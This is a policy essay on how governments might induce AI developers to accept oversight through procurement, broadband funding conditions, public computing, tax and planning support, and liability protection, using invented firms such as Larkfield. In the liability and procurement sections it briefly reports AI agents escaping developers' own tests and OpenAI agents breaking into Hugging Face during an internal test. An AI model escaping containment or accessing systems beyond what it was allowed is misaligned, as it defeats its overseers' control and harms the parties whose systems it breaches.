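A health ministry might use a contract to get Larkfield to run larger biology trials. The Pentagon used one to remove limits on dangerous uses, and the next administration could reverse that demand without asking Congress. *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, a law firm article in the National Law Review, suggests that the ruling may let the government exclude other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. A future government might try to use the same law against a developer whose models are badly tested and unreliable.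 But this would only affect what the government buys, and the developer could still sell the same models to everyone else.

### Broadband money and state AI laws

The Trump administration also tried to use federal funding to discourage states from regulating AI. The executive order of December 2025 directed the Commerce Department to deny some broadband funding to states with AI laws it judged "onerous". The money came from a $42.45 billion programme to connect homes to the internet. Only funds left over after paying for the networks were at risk, an amount that officials and analysts put at around $21 billion nationally.

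In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to strip a similar provision from a budget bill. The provision would have tied new broadband money to a pause on state AI laws. The vote made it harder to argue that Congress had authorised the order's condition.

California's share of the programme was about $1.86 billion. If half of that was at risk, the state stood to lose some $930 million once, or about 0.3 per cent of an annual budget of over $300 billion. Under the drinking-age law, South Dakota risked losing a broadly similar share, under 0.5 per cent, and every state eventually complied. But that loss would have recurred every year, Congress itself had set the condition, and a state knew exactly what to do to keep its money, whereas the word "onerous" gives a legislature much less guidance.

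New York's governor signed the RAISE Act just over a week after the order. Illinois passed its frontier law in 2026, California added two laws on AI auditors, and none of the three states repealed its existing rules. The threat therefore failed in the states where it was most needed. It may have had more effect on poorer, rural states. West Virginia's full allocation was about $1.2 billion, more than a fifth of its annual general revenue budget. There would be no record if legislators there decided not to introduce an AI bill.

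### Public computers

Governments also give away computing time, which AI researchers badly need. The US National AI Research Resource has provided it to researchers and teachers as a pilot programme since January 2024. California's SB 53 set up a group to design CalCompute, a public cluster, but the legislature still has to fund it. Britain spent about £225 million on Isambard-AI, a Bristol machine with some 5,400 specialised chips. The EU runs "AI factories" that offer supercomputer time to scientists and small companies, and plans far larger "gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each.

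None of these gives a government much leverage over a leading developer. Isambard-AI cost roughly 0.03 per cent of the approximately $895 billion that Anthropic has committed to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. In the American pilot, companies arguably have leverage over the government instead, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia are among those that donate resources to it.

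Governments can use public computing centres to influence places like Thornby, the invented research institute that can't survive without its grant. Some academic groups train models only on biological data. These models are potentially dangerous, but Brundage and colleagues' definition of frontier AI excludes them. A public computing centre could require safety checks before running such training. It would also find breaches easily, because it can see which jobs are running on its machine, and it could suspend one user without harming others.

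These programmes choose projects mainly for their scientific or economic value and rely on acceptable-use rules. They could borrow the rule for recombinant DNA grants, under which an institution that takes any federal money for recombinant DNA research must follow the guidelines in all its research of that kind. Thornby would then have to apply the same precautions to a biological model it trained on rented commercial machines. Checking that would be harder, because the public centre cannot observe those machines.

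The gigafactories might eventually matter more. A European developer that could not afford its own data centre might accept intrusive inspection in return for 100,000 chips. Larkfield has plenty of private money and would probably decline.

### Land, power and tax

Even the richest developers need land, electricity and planning permission, which are harder to get elsewhere. Suppose Larkfield's next data centre would earn £30 million a month. Government help connecting it to the grid six months earlier would be worth £180 million in sales, compared with £8 million for the biology trials the health ministry wanted. Tax breaks can be just as large. A break worth 1 per cent of Anthropic's commitments would be about $9 billion, some 45 times the ceiling of its Pentagon award.

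The US government has attached safety terms to its support for AI developers before. In January 2025 President Biden issued an order offering federal sites for AI data centres, on conditions that included assessing the security implications of the models developed there. Trump revoked the order six months later, before it was clear whether developers would accept the terms.

Recent proposals attach different conditions. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Mark Warner that would make data-centre tax benefits depend on efficiency and sustainability. A House bill would make data centres pay the full cost of the energy and infrastructure they need. In November 2026, American voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Developers therefore have good reason to make concessions, but people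 living near data centres usually want lower electricity bills and less noise. A politician who uses this leverage for biology trials has less left to meet those demands.

States and countries also compete for these buildings. If one state requires an inspector, Larkfield can build in another. A national condition would be harder to avoid, though Larkfield could still build abroad.

Developers rent much of their computing from cloud companies, so a tax break for data centres often goes to the cloud company rather than the developer training the models. The government would have to make the cloud company pass the inspection condition on to its customers, and would need to be able to suspend the tax break if a customer refused inspection. Once a data centre is running, a government can't easily take back planning permission, but it can withhold part of a yearly tax benefit, a threat small enough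 that ministers might carry it out.

### Protection from lawsuits

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) suggests an inducement that would cost the treasury almost nothing. Under a new statute, the government would authorise several private bodies to oversee developers, and developers could choose whether to join one. A developer that joined and showed that it met a heightened standard of care would be protected from tort claims (civil lawsuits for harm) when customers misuse its models.

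Ball wants several competing oversight bodies because he doubts that a central regulator could adapt quickly enough and thinks nobody yet knows which method is best. His proposal would also cover the whole company, including its internal models and research practices. A purchasing contract is much narrower and usually covers only the product the government buys.

Suppose Larkfield sees a 2 per cent chance each year of losing a £2 billion lawsuit over misuse. Its expected loss is £40 million a year, so full protection would be worth far more than the £8 million cost of oversight. The government could also credibly threaten to withdraw the protection, because hospitals would keep their software and the government would lose nothing. But if Larkfield thinks the chance is only 0.2 per cent, its expected loss is £4 million and it would not accept the oversight.

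An offer of liability protection is worth more when developers have more to fear from the courts. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that a White House task force is studying how existing liability law might apply to AI companies. Crowell & Moring list two bills that would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' developers and operators. If Congress passed a strong liability law, many developers would accept a good deal of oversight in return for protection from it. Segerson and Miceli's model of voluntary agreements is similar, in that a company offers more when a costly law is more likely. Liability protection therefore still depends on compulsion, because a developer with nothing to fear from the law has no reason to accept oversight in return for protection.

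Under Ball's proposal, a person harmed by a customer's misuse might get no compensation from a developer that had joined the scheme, and the customer may be anonymous or bankrupt. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but a developer that can choose among competing overseers is still tempted to pick a lenient one, just as a Gujarat textile mill is when it chooses its auditor. Assigning overseers at random would help, but it would somewhat reduce the competition Ball wants.

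Liability also understates the worst harms. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, as quoted by Nolan, that even the whole insurance industry may lack "sufficient capacity" to cover a catastrophic incident. A developer can't pay out more than it owns, so a disaster that costs society a hundred times the company's value costs its shareholders no more than one that bankrupts it. The liability shield would therefore be worth too little to the company in the cases an inspectorate would care about most.

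The shield also covers misuse by customers, but many of the incidents of 2026 involved agents that escaped from developers' own tests. It seems right to leave developers liable for those escapes. Extending the shield to cover them would make the offer more attractive, but it would also protect Larkfield from the consequences of its own carelessness.

### Can a buyer set the standard?

The best argument for procurement is that a buyer's influence can exceed its share of the market. Larkfield may find it cheaper to test every model to the government's standard than to run two testing programmes. Hospitals and banks can copy the government's contract clauses if they lack the expertise to write their own. Assessors who train for government work can sell their services to other customers.

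There is decent evidence that government purchasing influences private markets. Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel found that when Californian cities required green certification for their own new buildings, private builders there also sought certification more often, and more local architects and suppliers learned how to provide it. In the mid-1980s, the US government ordered about 5,000 cars with driver's airbags for its own fleet, at a time when they were hard to buy. But new federal rules on automatic restraints were also coming, so the later spread of airbags can't be attributed to the order alone.

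The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic offers some evidence that governments can use purchasing to influence AI developers. Officials asked contractors to certify that they were not using Claude, which extended the demand through the supply chain. They could instead ask contractors to use only models that had passed an outside examination. A developer that sold nothing directly to the Pentagon might then seek the examination to keep its customers among defence firms, and the revenue at stake would be far larger than any award.

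But a green building is much the same whoever owns it, while an AI developer can easily make a separate product for the government. Anthropic had already built Claude Gov, with different safeguards from its commercial model. Larkfield could do the same and let the examiner see only the government version. A contract clause about a product also gives the buyer no obvious right to inspect models that exist only inside the company. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and a hospital buying scheduling software would have had little basis for asking to inspect that test.

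Other buyers are likely to copy the contract clauses that are cheap and useful to them. A bank would gladly copy a clause on whether a model leaks its customers' data. It has much less reason to pay extra for proof that the model won't help a stranger make a pathogen. Most British firms have stayed out of Cyber Essentials, even though better computer security benefits the firm itself.

A government could still use procurement to spread a common method for a biology trial, especially if it paid to develop the method and published it for anyone to use. The contract should apply that method to the model Larkfield sells to everyone, because other buyers gain little from a test of a version made only for the government.
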